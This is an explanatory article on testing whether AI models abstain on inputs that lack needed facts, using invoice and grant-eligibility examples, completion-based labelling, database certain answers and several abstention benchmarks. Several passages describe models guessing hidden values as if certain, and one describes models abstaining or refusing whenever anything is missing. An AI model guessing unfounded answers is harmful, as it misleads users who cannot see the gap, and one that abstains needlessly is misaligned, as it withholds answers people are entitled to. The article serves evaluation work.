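# Testing whether AI models abstain on ambiguous inputs, and keeping the test cases as permanent regression tests

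## What does it mean to test whether a model abstains?

Abstention testing checks whether an AI model refrains from guessing when its input does not settle the question. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions or work through documents. Real documents can lack necessary information. A letter may omit a crucial date, or a stain may cover a figure in a scan. If the model guesses what is missing, its answer looks just like a correct one, so readers have no reason to doubt it. A tester can catch the guess by deciding beforehand which responses are acceptable, and can then keep the case and rerun it whenever the model or its instructions change.

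Suppose a user asks "How much do we owe?" about three versions of an invoice. In the whole version, the answer is the stated total, 1,200 euros. The conditional version adds the line "2 percent off if paid within 10 days", but the file gives no payment date, so the amount due is either 1,176 or 1,200 euros. In the damaged version, a stain hides the hundreds digit, so the total reads 1,?00 euros, and the page has no line items from which to calculate it. Ten totals, from 1,000 to 1,900 euros, fit the legible digits. Each of these totals gives a *completion*, a full version of the document consistent with everything legible and stated in the incomplete one.

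On the damaged invoice, a good model abstains. *Abstention* means withholding a definite answer because the evidence does not settle the question, and saying so, as in "The hundreds digit is unreadable, so this copy does not show the amount." On the conditional invoice, the model can do better with a *conditional answer*, which gives each possible answer with the condition under which it holds, such as "1,176 euros if paid within ten days, 1,200 euros after that." *Clarification* means asking the user to resolve an ambiguity in the request, as in "Which of the two attached invoices do you mean?" *Escalation* means passing the case to an accountable human to decide, here perhaps a clerk who can call the supplier.

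*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a proposed method for specifying and testing business AI systems, also defines abstaining, clarifying and escalating separately, for diagnostic reasons. If a log records only that the model "did not resolve" a case, nobody can tell whether evidence was missing, the request was unclear or the risk was too high for a machine to decide. These categories can overlap, though. A model that asks "When will you pay?" is asking the user a question, as it would to clarify a request, but here the request was clear and only a fact was missing. A sensible tester accepts the question anyway, since the user probably knows the date.

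### Why "I don't know" is too narrow

The easiest test to automate looks for one fixed phrase. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learns to abstain by writing "I don't know" in a box, and its evaluation counts abstentions by exact match. This takes little compute and needs no second model as judge. The test is fair to a model that has learned this convention, but it would misjudge other models on the conditional invoice. It would count "1,176 euros within ten days, otherwise 1,200" as a failure to abstain, even though most accounts departments would prefer that response to the boxed phrase.

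Other tests count more kinds of response as abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs its judging model to accept a response that acknowledges the ambiguity in a question and then answers each possible reading. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of such tests, also counts caveats and partial answers. In one of its examples, a dog owner gives a prescription of 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A useful partial answer would be "Five milligrams for every kilogram your dog weighs."

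A wide definition has a drawback too, because it can count a guess as abstention. On the damaged invoice, a lenient judge might pass "The total appears to be 1,200 euros, but please verify" because of the caveat, even though the figure is a guess. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), calls such mixtures partial abstention and treats abstention as a spectrum. This describes the behaviour well, but the tester still has to decide how much abstention is enough to pass.

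The solution is to list a set of acceptable outcomes for each case, as Song also proposes, and pass the model if it produces any of them. For the invoice, the sets could look like this.

| Version | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1,200 euros | Any other amount, or holding back |
| Conditional | Both amounts with their conditions; a statement that the payment date is missing; a question about the date | 1,176 or 1,200 euros alone |
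| Damaged | A statement that the digit is unreadable; escalation | Any single amount |

Such a set becomes the *known ground truth* of the case when the tester fixes and justifies it before running any model. The whole version matters as much as the other two. It is their answerable *twin*, differing only in the added condition or the hidden digit. If a model abstains on the twin, that is an *avoidable abstention*, because the evidence was sufficient.

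### What exactly is missing

Four different gaps can leave a model without a sound answer, and each has its own remedy.

- *The request is ambiguous.* The user attaches two invoices and asks for "the total". Only the user can say which one.
- *The document lacks a fact.* The conditional invoice is perfectly legible, but no reading of it, however careful, produces a payment date.
- *The document is damaged.* The digit did exist, and the supplier's own copy presumably still shows it. A better scan might be enough.
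- *The model lacks knowledge.* Suppose the user asks whether the invoice applies the tax rate that was in force in Portugal in 2009. Nothing is wrong with the page or the question, and a tax adviser could answer. The model may simply not know.

Kirichenko and colleagues make a similar distinction between the request and the document. They use "underspecified intent" when information is missing from the question and "underspecified context" when it is missing from the material that comes with it. Statisticians have older terms for two kinds of uncertainty, *aleatoric* when it lies in the input itself and *epistemic* when it comes from what the model does not know. In that sense the tax question is epistemic and the other three gaps are aleatoric. More training may well teach a model Portuguese tax history, but it cannot recover a digit hidden by a stain, so better models will not remove the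 problem entirely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent at any model size, because some real-world questions are inherently unanswerable.

Refusing on grounds of policy is different from abstaining for lack of evidence. Suppose the user asks the model to change the bank details on the whole invoice so that the money goes to a different account. The page is legible and the request is clear, but the model should still decline. Wen and colleagues count this as abstention, with "human values" as a third ground beside the query and the model's knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues leave it out and test only questions that nobody could answer definitively from the information given. The narrower usage is better for testing, because a test that counts both would credit a model with caution when it merely refuses too readily. A tester can tell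 the two apart by supplying the missing fact. Abstention for lack of evidence should then disappear, while a policy refusal should remain.

### The terms in numbers

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 invoices, some complete and some incomplete, and it answers 80 and abstains on 20. Its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, is 80 percent. If 4 of the 80 answers are wrong, its *selective risk*, the error rate among the inputs it answers, is 5 percent. Neither figure means much alone, because a useless model that answers one easy invoice correctly and abstains on the other 99 has a selective risk of zero.

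*Confidence* is the number that a model, or the software around it, attaches to an answer, such as 90 percent for "the total is 1,200 euros." *Calibration* is how closely these numbers match the share of answers that are correct. Of 50 answers given at 90 percent, about 45 should be correct, and if only 30 are, the model is badly overconfident. Coverage and selective risk usually depend on confidence, because a common design lets the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if higher-confidence answers are more often correct.

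A *regression fixture* is a stored input with its expected outcome, which testers rerun after every change to catch behaviour that has worsened. The damaged invoice might pass after eleven updates and fail after the twelfth, when the model reports 1,200 euros. An average score can easily hide such a failure. Song describes an illustrative release that raises overall accuracy from 86 to 91 percent while adding a 4 percent regression on a compliance rule. A *release gate* is a rule that blocks deployment of a new version when specified tests fail. A model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so one pass is weak evidence. Testers therefore also use *pass^k*, the share of test cases on which all *k* repeated runs succeed. A fixture that passes nine runs out of ten does not count as a success when *k* is 10.

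### From character readers to language models

Abstention was studied decades before language models. Highleyman (1962) allowed a machine reading printed characters to reject a pattern as unrecognisable and did not count the rejection as an error. Chow worked out the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts the most probable reading if its probability is at least 1 − *t* and otherwise rejects the pattern. The threshold *t* can be set from costs. If the machine reads payment amounts and a wrong payment costs ten times as much as having a clerk check the page, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below one in ten, so *t* is 0.1. A smudged figure that is a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3 goes to the clerk.

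For any given error rate, Chow's rule rejects as few inputs as possible. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually are not. It also cites later work in which the rule did poorly when the estimated probabilities were far from the true ones. This is why research on abstention often discusses calibration.

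*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that grew out of this. It separates *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot capture the right relationship between input and answer (sometimes because the input lacks a needed feature), from *novelty rejection*, where the input is too unlike the training data. It also covers handing rejected cases to a human expert.

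*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) brought the idea to language tests on a large scale with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that could not be answered from the paragraphs to an existing set of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions so that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act appears a few words later. On these questions, abstaining scored 1 and any other response scored 0. About half of all wrong answers, from both people and machines, were the plausible ones the crowdworkers had planned.

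The results show why a test needs answerable cases too. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 out of 100, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. The best system the team tried scored 66.3, and humans scored 89.5. The set had flaws. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions, they found that 7 were answerable. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) reports that a later analysis found the unanswerable questions generally easy to detect.

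Many prominent tests still give no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. With the damaged invoice, if all ten digits are equally likely, a guess earns a tenth of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing.

Current abstention benchmarks try to correct for this by mixing questions that have answers with questions that do not. AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets, and some of its mathematics and science items are copies of answerable problems with everything before the final question deleted. Each copy can be paired with its original, but the two differ much more than an invoice and a copy with a single digit missing. RefusalBench, as *EARS* (2026) describes it, makes controlled changes to the wording of answerable questions. *EARS*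 reasonably warns that such synthetic cases may not resemble what users send. Training has also begun to reflect finer distinctions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) treats giving useful clarification after abstaining as a skill that needs its own training.

### Three things under test

A test on the damaged invoice can check the decision to abstain, the confidence score, and the handoff to a human. Any of these can fail while the others work.

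A good confidence score may not guarantee a good decision about whether to abstain. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested how well the probability that a model assigned to its own answer could sort questions, using five small open models. The measure was the chance that a score ranks a random pair in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Confidence scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Signals read from inside the models scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the second task, but a simple count of the words in the question reached 0.87, so much of that success came from how the benchmark words its questions. On questions from real Reddit users, some of which rested on a false premise, confidence fell to 0.50 to 0.58 and the internal signals to roughly 0.7. The models had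 at most 14 billion parameters and the first experiment used about 300 questions per model, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems, but they are reason enough to test the decision and the score separately.

The route to a human is mostly ordinary software, and testers can check it like any other software. Song proposes checking that the system stops before it does anything irreversible, and that it then follows the reviewer's decision to approve or reject. The interface can also break the route, for instance by showing a green "Confirmed" card when the system returns "insufficient evidence". Even if the model handles the damaged invoice perfectly, the company can still pay the wrong amount if the case goes into a queue that nobody opens before the due date.

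## How can an ambiguous input have a known correct outcome?

A tester can label the damaged invoice without knowing its total, because the label depends only on whether the page shows the total. Anyone can check that the hundreds digit can't be determined from the page, so the correct response is to abstain.

### The completions criterion

To determine the correct outcome systematically, the tester lists every way the document could be completed and works out the answer for each. If the answer is always the same, the model should give it. If the answers differ, the model should abstain, ask for clarification or answer conditionally.

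Let *E* be the evidence, *C(E)* the set of its completions, and *q(c)* the answer to the question in completion *c*. The set of different answers is *A* = { *q(c)* : *c* in *C(E)* }. The evidence settles the question exactly when *A* has one member. If *C(E)* is empty, the evidence contradicts itself, as when legible line items of 700 and 500 euros appear above a legible total of 1,300. The model should then report the conflict.

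The invoices get their labels this way.

| Invoice | Completions | Different answers | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1,200 euros | Answer |
| Conditional | One for each possible payment date | 1,176 and 1,200 euros | Answer conditionally, say that the date is missing, or ask for it |
| Damaged, no line items | 10 | 1,000, 1,100 and so on up to 1,900 euros | Abstain or escalate |
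| Damaged, with legible line items of 700 and 500 euros | 1 | 1,200 euros | Answer |

The conditional invoice can be completed with many dates, but these lead to only two amounts. Grouping the dates by amount gives the conditional answer, because each group is the condition for one amount.

The last row has the same stain as the row above it, but the line items add up to 1,200 euros, so the hidden digit must be a 2. Abstaining there would be avoidable. This label assumes that the total is the sum of the line items, which would be false if there were an unlisted delivery charge.

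The correct label depends on both the document and the question. Suppose a director must sign for any payment above 5,000 euros, and a clerk asks whether the damaged invoice needs that signature. All ten possible totals are below 2,000 euros, so the answer is no, and a model that abstains because of the stain is wrong. A model can also safely say that the total is between 1,000 and 1,900 euros, because all ten totals fall in that range.

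The criterion does not cover a model's ignorance. The Portuguese tax rate for 2009 is the same however the invoice is completed, so the question has one correct answer even if a model hasn't learned it. A model that doesn't know the rate should still abstain, but the tester cannot tell from the document which models know it.

### Certain answers in databases

Database researchers worked out the same idea decades ago. Business databases often have blanks, called *nulls*, where a value exists but nobody has recorded it. A *certain answer* is one that holds whatever the missing values are. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) traces this approach to the late 1970s and describes it as the dominant one in the research literature.

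*Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (Imieliński and Lipski, 1984) sets out precise conditions for reasoning with tables with missing values. In one example, Smith in London supplies an unknown quantity of nails, while Brown supplies bolts and Jones supplies 40,000 nuts, both from unknown locations. If someone asks which suppliers are in London, only Smith is a certain answer, because Brown and Jones might be there or somewhere else.

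Imieliński and Lipski require a system to be *safe*, meaning it derives no incorrect conclusions, and *complete*, meaning it derives every valid conclusion that its query language can express. Abstention tests need both requirements. A model is unsafe if it guesses the hidden digit and incomplete if it abstains on an invoice whose line items determine the total.

Their more elaborate tables also help with documents. One records that the same unknown teacher gives the database course on Monday and Thursday, so any completion must put the same name in both places. Likewise, if a stain hides the same digit in an invoice total and on its payment slip, the two digits must match, so there are ten completions instead of a hundred. Another table comes close to a conditional answer. Its extra column for conditions can record that nails come from either Smith in London or Brown in New York, but not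 both.

### Where labels come from

The simplest method is usually to start with a document whose answer is known, remove one fact, and keep the original as the answerable twin. The mathematics questions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, for example, are grade-school problems from a set called QuestBench, each with a single variable removed.

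This method fails when the removed fact can be recovered from what remains, as with the stained total above two legible line items. The tester can check this quickly by putting two different values into the gap. If both fit the rest of the document and lead to different answers, the evidence does not settle the question. The tester can prove that the evidence does settle it only by ruling out every alternative.

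*Logical entailment* means deriving the label from stated rules, by hand or with a program that goes through the completions. It suits contracts, tax rules and payment terms, and it needs no original. The label can be wrong if the rules are incomplete. For example, if the tester forgets the discount clause, the program will wrongly label the conditional invoice as answerable. The work can also grow quickly, since one missing digit gives ten completions and six give a million. Console and colleagues note that for a broad class of database queries, computing certain answers probably takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the data.

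Ordinary database software can produce wrong labels for ambiguous test cases. Console and colleagues give the example of a small bookshop database in which two customers, John and Mary, have each paid for one order. They blank out the order number in Mary's payment and run queries in SQL, the standard database language. A query for customers without a paid order now returns Mary, although the data do not establish that she has none. Another query looks for customers who have paid for order 2 or for some order other than order 2. Any order number satisfies that condition, so Mary should be included, but the query returns only John. A tester who used these results as labels would record an unfounded answer in the first case and an avoidable abstention in the second.

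*Many human judgements* can supply labels where no rule does, such as for whether a letter is threatening. The usual practice is to ask several people and keep the majority answer. But people overlook missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* analysed responses from 83 people who classified questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". They recognised unanswerable questions well above chance but less reliably than answerable ones, and the difference came from the mathematics problems. The experiment was exploratory and used only 24 questions, but it suggests that a majority vote could mislabel some cases that a simple check with two completions would get right.

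A vote can also hide why people disagree. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three reasons: people interpret a task differently, they make mistakes, and they have to pick one option even when they find several reasonable. They model the observed votes as *O* = *F*(*E*θ), where θ gives the share of people who would accept each set of options after careful thought, *E* (not the evidence in this formula) adds the mistakes, and *F* describes how people choose when they may name only one option.

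Suppose ten clerks must say whether "within 10 days" runs from the date on the invoice or from the day it arrived, and they vote 8 to 2 for the invoice date. All ten may find both readings reasonable, and eight happened to pick the same one. Or two clerks may firmly disagree with the rest, or may have misread the question. These cases should be labeled differently even though the vote is the same. Guerdan and colleagues' alternative is to let people select every option they find reasonable, which would at least reveal the case where all ten accept both readings.

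Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they chose by the usual method, agreement with a single human label, performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose when they allowed for several reasonable ratings. This result comes from one dataset, and people notoriously disagree about what is toxic, so the gap may well be smaller for invoices.

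*Frequency counts in a large body of text* provide a probability for each answer, which is useful for testing confidence scores. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) used such counts to extend two older question sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, into MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) has 2,042 clearly worded questions that each have several correct answers, such as who judged the first season of a television show. AmbigQA contains ambiguously worded questions.

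Tomov and colleagues obtained their probabilities in several steps.

1. A language model rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. It also picked a keyword from the question. A search program then looked for passages containing both the keyword and a candidate answer in English Wikipedia, split into about 65 million short passages.
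3. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact in question. For the founder of Apple, a passage saying that Steve Jobs was its chief executive would not count.
4. The researchers divided the count for each answer by the total for all the answers, and dropped any question with an answer that had no matches.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 35, 36 and 28 percent. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 matches and Anna 91, which gives 67 and 33 percent. MAQA\* contains 468 questions and AmbigQA\* contains 2,553. Tomov and colleagues used these datasets to show that common measures of a model's uncertainty become unreliable when a question has several correct answers.

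These counts measure how often people write about a fact, not how correct it is. Oxygen, for example, is as essential to a fire as heat, even if people write about one more often. Tomov and colleagues chose the method because models learn from text, so an ideal model with unlimited training data should match the frequencies in that text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar results, which suggests that they are stable but does not show that they are the right target.

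Frequencies don't determine the outcome of an individual case either. If a company pays 95 percent of its invoices within ten days, 1,176 euros is probably the right amount for the conditional invoice, and a tester could reasonably check whether a model's confidence in that amount is near 95 percent. But the invoice could be one of the other 5 percent, so answering only "1,176 euros" is still a guess.

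*Frozen* and the fire triangle also show that a question can have several correct answers without being ambiguous. "Elsa" and "Anna" are both right in every completion, so the model can name either one. On the damaged invoice, only one of the ten totals is right, and the page does not show which.

### Who decides which completions count?

A critic can accept the criterion and still object to the word "every". Even the whole invoice has more than one possible completion. The supplier may have issued a credit note yesterday, a colleague may already have paid half, or the printed total may be a typing error. Each possibility is consistent with the page and changes what the company owes. Libkin (2015) observes that incomplete data can suggest a "perhaps infinite" number of possible worlds. If all of them count, a model should abstain on nearly every document. The tester must therefore exclude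 some completions as far-fetched. Competent accountants will disagree about which to exclude, so the "known" ground truth looks like the opinion of whoever made the choice.

The page alone doesn't determine a label, so this objection is partly right, but testers can state their assumptions. Database theory has a standard way to do this. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the recorded facts are complete except for the blanks, so a completion may only fill blanks. Under the *open-world assumption*, it may also add new facts, such as a credit note. For the invoices, a tester can adopt a closed world by writing: "The invoice is genuine, its printed figures are correct, the file contains every related document, and nobody has paid anything yet." The model needs the same information in its instructions. Otherwise it might sensibly ask whether anyone has already paid, and the tester would have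 no good reason to fail it.

The objection is also much weaker against labels that require abstention, because adding completions cannot make conflicting answers agree. A critic who imagines a credit note for the damaged invoice only gives the model another reason to abstain. For these labels, the tester needs just two clearly plausible completions that lead to different answers, such as payment on day 5 and payment on day 20. The assumptions matter more for the whole invoice and other answerable twins, where a single extra completion can overturn the label.

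Console and colleagues describe a more relaxed standard that keeps an answer if it is correct with probability 1 in a randomly chosen possible world, so a few freak completions don't rule it out. This standard still requires judgement, because someone has to define "randomly chosen".

### Disagreement about the rule itself

Experts sometimes disagree about what a question or rule means even when they have all the facts. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *task indeterminacy* for cases where some test items have more than one correct response. It can come from ambiguity, where the instructions allow several interpretations, or from vagueness, where they leave the boundary between categories unclear. The paper's example is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as an affectionate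 name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur.

Most tests nonetheless store one *gold label* per item, usually by combining several people's ratings. Guerdan and colleagues replace it with a *valid response set*, every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. In their simulation, gold labels underestimated model performance, and the error grew with the share of indeterminate items. For example, suppose 20 of 100 items have two valid answers, and a model always gives a valid answer but matches the gold label on only half of those 20. It scores 90 when it should score 100. The simulation used randomly generated data, so it shows the direction of the error but not its size in real tests.

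Guerdan and colleagues also offer a way to correct existing scores without relabelling every item. Suppose a test of 100 items gives a score of 90, with 10 mismatches. If the tester knows only that about 20 of the items are indeterminate, the true score could be anywhere from 90 to 100. If the tester also knows which items they are, and only 4 of the mismatches are among them, the true score is at most 94. Low agreement between raters is one rough sign that an item is indeterminate.

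An abstention test should pass only responses that remain acceptable whichever completion turns out to be true. On the damaged invoice, a statement that the digit is unreadable would qualify. Guerdan and colleagues instead pass a response that fits at least one reasonable interpretation, which makes sense when raters can only choose yes or no. On the invoice, that rule would pass all ten possible totals from 1,000 to 1,900 euros, although nine of them are wrong. The instructions that Kirichenko and colleagues give to the judging model in AbstentionBench work roughly like the first rule, since they rule out a single answer without any disclaimer.

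Two people can label each case so that the set doesn't reflect one person's opinion. Each writes down the assumptions, the completions and the acceptable outcomes before seeing the other's work. Listing completions is better than giving an overall impression because it shows where the two labels differ. For instance, one labeller may have missed the line items and will probably correct the label at once. Both people can miss the same clause, so agreement doesn't prove a label correct, but comparing labels catches many ordinary mistakes with little effort.

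If two competent labellers still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the rule itself is probably unclear. Asking whoever wrote the rule is better than adding a third vote, which would only produce a majority. In this example, the person responsible for the payment terms can say whether the ten days run from the invoice date or from arrival. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest adding context to ambiguous items and refining vague definitions. Once the rule's writer has decided, the tester can add the clarified rule to the case and relabel it. If the wording stays as it is, the case can still test that ambiguity. The acceptable outcomes are then an answer for each reading, a question about which reading applies, or escalation to the person who can decide.

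## How are documents with unmet conditions turned into test cases?

Once the wording of a rule is clear, a tester can make test cases from it by describing a situation that the rule settles and then deleting a fact. For example, an invented heating grant might have this rule: "An applicant is eligible if the household earns less than 20,000 euros a year and includes a child under five, or if the applicant receives disability benefit."

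### Building a case step by step

1. *Write the rule as a logical formula.* Call the income condition A, the child B and the disability benefit C. An applicant is eligible if (A and B) or C.
2. *Write a scenario that settles it.* "Nora has applied for the grant. Her household earns 17,000 euros a year. She receives disability benefit." This makes A and C true. It doesn't mention children, but C is enough on its own, so Nora is eligible.
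3. *Remove one fact.* Delete the last sentence, so that the scenario gives only the income.
4. *Check that the answer turned on that fact.* There may or may not be a young child, and Nora may or may not receive the benefit, which makes four completions. She is eligible in three of them but not in the fourth, where both are missing. The answers differ, so the scenario no longer settles the question.
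5. *Keep the complete version as the twin.* It is complete in the sense that it settles the question, even though it leaves out B.
6. *Add a control.* Go back to the twin and delete the income sentence instead. Nora still receives disability benefit, so she is still eligible.

| Version | States | Silent on | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | A and C | B | Eligible |
| Ambiguous case | A | B and C | Conditional answer, question or abstention |
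| Control | C | A and B | Eligible |

For the ambiguous case, a good conditional answer would be "Yes if your household includes a child under five or you receive disability benefit, otherwise no." A question about just one of the two facts should also pass, because a yes to either would be enough to answer the original question.

The twin exposes a model that abstains whenever anything is missing. Such a model abstains on the twin because the scenario doesn't mention a child, although Nora is eligible with or without one. Abstaining is correct on the ambiguous case, so this model would get a perfect score on a test made only of ambiguous cases.

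Harmless gaps like this are common. A scenario can state each of the three facts as true, state it as false, or leave it out, which makes 27 possible scenarios. At least one fact is missing in 19 of them, but 8 of those 19 still have a definite answer (6 yes and 2 no), so a model that abstained whenever a fact was missing would get those 8 wrong.

*Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024) gives a similar example about a childbirth benefit. The applicant's partner must either be the child's biological father or have lived with her for at least three years. She says he is the father, so it doesn't matter how long he has lived with her. She doesn't mention whether she has an unemployment certificate or claims other benefits, and the answer depends on both. A good response asks about these two requirements but not about how long he has lived with her. In general, a group of conditions joined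 by "or" is met once one is true, and a group joined by "and" fails once one is false.

The labels treat a condition as unknown when the applicant doesn't mention it. But people who ask about a grant tend to mention the benefit that would qualify them, so leaving it out often means they don't receive it. The tester should therefore tell the model that applicants may have left out relevant facts. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably assume that the applicant in the ambiguous case doesn't receive the benefit and answer "not eligible".

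### Where the method comes from

*Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduces the ConditionalQA dataset, built from 652 pages of the UK government's website. Crowdworkers in the UK saw only a page's table of contents and opening, then wrote a personal scenario and a question. They didn't know the answer, so they left out facts much as real enquirers do. A second group, whom the researchers trained one to one, read the whole page and recorded every possible answer with its unmet conditions.

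In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help with funeral costs. The stored answers are "yes", on condition that she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no", on condition that another close relative of the deceased is in work. Each condition is a whole element of the web page, such as a paragraph or list item, so a program can compare a model's list of conditions with the stored one. Of the 3,427 questions, 803 have at least one conditional answer and 149 have no answer on the page.

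The scoring multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer matches the stored one exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The second is an *F1 score* for the conditions, which combines precision *P*, the share of the listed conditions that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the required conditions that the model listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a "yes" has two conditions and a model gives "yes" with only one of them, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the model scores 0.67. A bare "yes" scores 0. For questions with several answers, the program averages over the stored answers. If the model gives more answers (*m*) than are stored (*n*), the program also multiplies the result by *e*^(1 − *m*/*n*). A model that gives both "yes" and "no" when only "yes" is correct therefore keeps at most 37 percent of the score, which discourages listing every conceivable answer.

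The three systems that Sun and colleagues tried got their best overall scores by never listing a condition, because most questions need none. An overall average can therefore reward a system that ignores conditions, so testers should report results on the conditional cases separately, as Sun and colleagues do.

Picking out conditions by eye is hard for people too. Human annotators answered a sample of 80 questions, and on the conditional ones they scored 74.7 out of 100 for the answers alone, but 48.3 when their conditions also had to match. They had instructions and ten worked examples but little training, so careful labellers could probably do better. Still, one person's list of conditions seems to be an unreliable label.

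Sun and colleagues also reversed the deletion step. They asked workers to choose one condition from a question's conditional answer and write it into the scenario, then sent the new version back to be answered again. This produced 325 more questions. Each is close to a twin of its original, but not always an exact one, because an answer with several conditions may still depend on the others.

*MDCR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a logic program to compute the answers instead of asking people to find them. Annotators first extract the eligibility conditions from 40 pages about scholarships and jobs and mark which ones are joined by "and" or "or". A sampling procedure then picks some conditions and sets each one to true or false, GPT-4 turns the result into a personal scenario, and annotators check the scenario for consistency. Finally, the logic program finds every group of unmentioned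 conditions that would produce the outcome.

MDCR's groups show which conditions are needed together, which ConditionalQA's plain lists don't. For Nora's ambiguous case, a plain list would read "B, C", which could mean that she needs both. MDCR would write [[B], [C]], two groups of one condition each, and either group is enough.

MDCR scores these groups in two ways. The strict score counts a group only if it matches exactly. The relaxed score gives partial credit, so a model that lists the two needed conditions and one extra gets an F1 of 0.8 for that group. The strict score suits cases where an extra condition does harm, such as by discouraging an eligible applicant.

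MDCR's questions ask whether a person *can* receive a scholarship, so the short answer is "yes" whenever that remains possible. MDCR scores the short answer separately from the conditions, so a "yes" alone would count as accurate in Nora's ambiguous case. This would make the results of an abstention test misleading, so a tester who borrows the format should fail any "yes" that comes without its conditions.

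Chen and colleagues also record how conditions in different documents relate. "Expecting to receive a high school diploma" and "be a graduating high school senior" mean the same thing, so a scenario that states one also settles the other. In other pairs, the conditions conflict or one includes the other. Ignoring these links would change the answer to 961 of the 3,414 questions, or 28 percent. The share is that high partly because the researchers limited the number of simple scenarios, but the same problem can arise within a single document. If Nora's scenario mentions her newborn, it settles B without containing the words "child under five". The check in step 4 therefore has to cover what the remaining sentences imply as well as what they state.

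ConditionalQA's omissions are natural, unlike MDCR's, but only MDCR has labels that anyone can recompute from a formula. Some real rules don't fit a formula. According to the government page, Ann "might not get" the payment if another relative is in work, and the word "might" leaves it unclear when that exception applies. A tester should treat this like any other unclear rule rather than read "might not" as "not".

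### Newer ways of removing the evidence

Researchers have since applied the same idea to questions that involve no eligibility rule. The quickest method, used for AbstentionBench's mathematics and science items, is to delete everything before the final question. Kirichenko and colleagues made three sets this way: GSM8K-Abstain (grade-school mathematics), GPQA-Abstain (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Math-Abstain (school and college mathematics). They first selected problems that had some context before the question, but a question may be answerable without its context. For example, a problem that describes a classroom and then asks for the square root of 144 remains answerable after the cut, so each copy still needs step 4.

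A more selective method removes only the details that matter, which first have to be identified. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find and remove the key details in multiple-choice medical exam questions. The resulting benchmark, MedAbstain, includes both the original and altered questions, each with and without an "abstain" option, so every altered question has an unaltered counterpart with the same choices.

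Human annotators then checked a sample. They rated the importance of the removed details from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential), with an average of 2.39, and judged abstention appropriate in 77.55 percent of cases. In the other 22 percent or so, a test that requires abstention would penalise a model for a reasonable answer. The published percentages fit 38 out of 49 cases, so the sample was probably small and the true rate of bad labels could be noticeably higher or lower. Even so, a human check is clearly needed after a model has labelled a detail "key". The annotators favoured abstention more than 90 percent of the time when they rated the missing detail 2 or 3, so a quick importance rating would remove many of the bad cases.

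For ambiguous questions, the smallest useful change may be a single word. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs such as "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" and the same question without "2006", which is ambiguous because several films have that title. The first question is rather too easy, since it contains its own answer. They used matched pairs because clear and ambiguous questions from separate collections also differ in topic and style, and a measurement can pick up those differences instead of the ambiguity.

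The procedure starts with a clear question from AmbigQA. A language model, Kimi-K3, makes it ambiguous by removing the phrase that limits it to one answer, or by replacing the subject with a name that several well-known things share. An automatic filter rejects pairs in which the original and altered questions differ too much in length or wording. Kimi-K3 then checks that the original has exactly one answer, that the altered version has several, that both concern the same topic, and that nothing else has changed.

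Of 1,200 such pairs, 1,199 passed the check. That could mean the generation worked almost perfectly, or that the model judged its own work too leniently. Itai and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias. Someone building a permanent test should have a person, or at least a different model, check a sample.

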